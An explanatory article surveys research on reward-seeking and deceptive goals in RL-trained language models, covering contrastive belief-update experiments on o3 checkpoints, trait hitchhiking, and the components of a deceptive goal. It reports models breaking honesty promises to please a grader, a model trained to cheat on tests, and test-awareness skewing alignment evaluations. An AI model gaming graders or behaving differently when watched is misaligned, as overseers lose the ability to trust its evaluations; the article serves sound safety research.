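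Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. The paper focuses on open models because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

### Reward-seeking during reinforcement learning

Evidence about goals is harder to get, because two models can behave identically in training for different reasons. A reward-seeker bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. If the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeker behaves just like a model that shares the developers' aims. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to distinguish the two by changing what a model believes about its grader.

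The researchers fine-tuned two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards completing tasks and company leaders who prefer honesty; for the other, the two preferences were swapped. The documents didn't describe how AI models respond to these preferences, so the copies had no example to imitate. The researchers checked their method on models trained to please a known authority. On short programming tasks, it identified the right authority each time.

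They then studied checkpoints from a training run for OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason before answering. This run focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had to choose between keeping a promise to be honest and breaking it to complete a task:

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards task completion | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
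|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The model's beliefs about the grader had almost five times as much effect at the later checkpoint. Across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints were also more likely to follow the grader's preferences on style, such as single or double quotation marks. Their choices between authorities other than the grader changed much less. In a separate experiment, training another model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests increased its average shift towards the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 percentage points.

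These results suggest that RL strengthened reward-seeking in this run, but they do not show that it always does. The trend was stronger in some evaluations than others. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with public checkpoints from before and after RL, and did not find it. The two models were trained differently, so the Olmo result does not contradict the o3 finding, but it makes that finding harder to generalise.

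Pretraining probably makes reward-seeking much easier to learn. A random network has no representation of a grader, while a pretrained model may already contain information from its training text about how developers score and train AI systems. RL then only has to connect this information to the model's actions.

### How a trait spreads without being rewarded

RL can strengthen a trait that the grader never checks, as long as it tends to appear in high-scoring answers. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. For a trait that we can recognise from an answer alone, one training step changes its average level T by

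ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

Here s is the amount of the trait in an answer, and ω is the factor by which the step multiplies that answer's probability. The covariance is positive if training favours answers with more of the trait. For example, if 10% of answers have a trait and a step makes them 1.5 times as likely on average, their share rises by 5 percentage points.

Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a language model with 500 million weights that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each training question included a hint suggesting one of the answers. The model was rewarded only for correct answers, but following the hints helped when they were often right. Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint in a later test. The equation closely predicted how this habit grew.

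A rare trait can spread quickly by this route. If its odds rise by half at every step, it takes about 34 steps to go from appearing in one in a million answers to appearing in half of them. Like a two-part circuit, the trait grows in proportion to its current level, so even starting very rare adds only a modest delay.

But the trait first has to appear in a sampled answer. The arithmetic experiment sampled 128 answers per step, and at that rate a trait found in one in a million answers would appear about once every 7,800 steps. It could become more common sooner if reinforcing other answers also raised its probability, since all answers depend on the same weights. Selection cannot make a trait more common if no possible answer shows it. Training can also change an internal trait by altering the model's internal state for the same answer.

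Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from several AI organisations, presents a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make traits more or less common during RL. They verified the framework in experiments with different RL pipelines.

Variety in the training tasks may be one of these pressures. A toy model in *Physics of RL* suggests that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In each environment, an agent can rely on task-specific skills or reason about what the grader will reward. If reasoning about the grader carries over between environments, the agent can improve at it in every environment, whereas it practises some task-specific skills in only one. When reward-seeking also starts with an advantage in skill, enough variety can make it dominant even if it was rare at first, though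 this takes more environments the rarer it was.

The model makes strong simplifying assumptions. For example, it assumes that getting better at a task in the ordinary way does not help the agent do it by reward-seeking. One commenter objected that the model leaves out how hard each skill is to learn. If reward-seeking depends on the same task-specific skills, an agent may do better by improving those skills further.

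Desirable traits can spread too, which developers could use to their advantage. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) used RL on realistic scenarios designed to encourage beneficial traits. The improvements extended beyond the areas used in training and persisted under adversarial pressure.

### The parts of a deceptive goal that remain

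A deceptive goal requires planning, knowledge of training, a long-term aim and a link between these three. Current models already have some ability to plan, and RL on long tasks directly rewards planning. They also have some situational awareness. OpenAI reports that this awareness appears to grow with capability, and that models' awareness of being tested has already affected the results of alignment evaluations.

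Training can reward a model for using this knowledge. Højmark and colleagues describe Anthropic's finding that unspoken reasoning about graders increased in its Claude Fable 5 model during training. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward, so at least in this model, knowledge of the grader was already influencing its actions.

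It is less clear that current models have a long-term aim of their own. Some of the people in a model's pretraining text pursue distant goals, so a model that learns to imitate that text can represent such an aim and act it out in a story. A deceptive goal requires much more, because the aim has to direct the model's behaviour across many tasks.

Reward-seeking does not provide that aim. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* explains that a typical reward-seeker cares only about the reward for its current actions, so copies of it generally have no common goal. A deceptive model would instead please the grader to serve a later aim. Højmark and colleagues call this instrumental reward-seeking, and their method does not distinguish it from valuing reward for its own sake.

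RL may not distinguish them either. If a model already seeks reward for its own sake, linking this behaviour to a long-term aim will not raise its score unless the aim improves its performance in some other way. We can treat the link as the weak part of the earlier four-part circuit, with the other three parts at 0.5. If a simple rival starts at zero and can produce the same output, the link grows from 0.01 to only about 0.14 before the error reaches zero. The circuit then produces about 2% of the output. If RL has already strengthened the rival, the link grows even less.

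Training would reinforce the link more if long-term aims improved performance, perhaps by making a model more persistent on long projects. It could also reinforce the link without any such benefit if the reasoning behind successful answers often included thoughts about protecting future goals. None of the experiments on reward-seeking or trait spread shows this happening. Researchers could test for it by measuring how often such reasoning appears before RL, whether it is more common in high-scoring answers, and whether removing it lowers the score.

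RL may not remove a link that forms for another reason, even if it never rewards that link. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model that correctly predicts what the grader wants will get a high reward, whatever its motive. Training then cannot penalise the motive.
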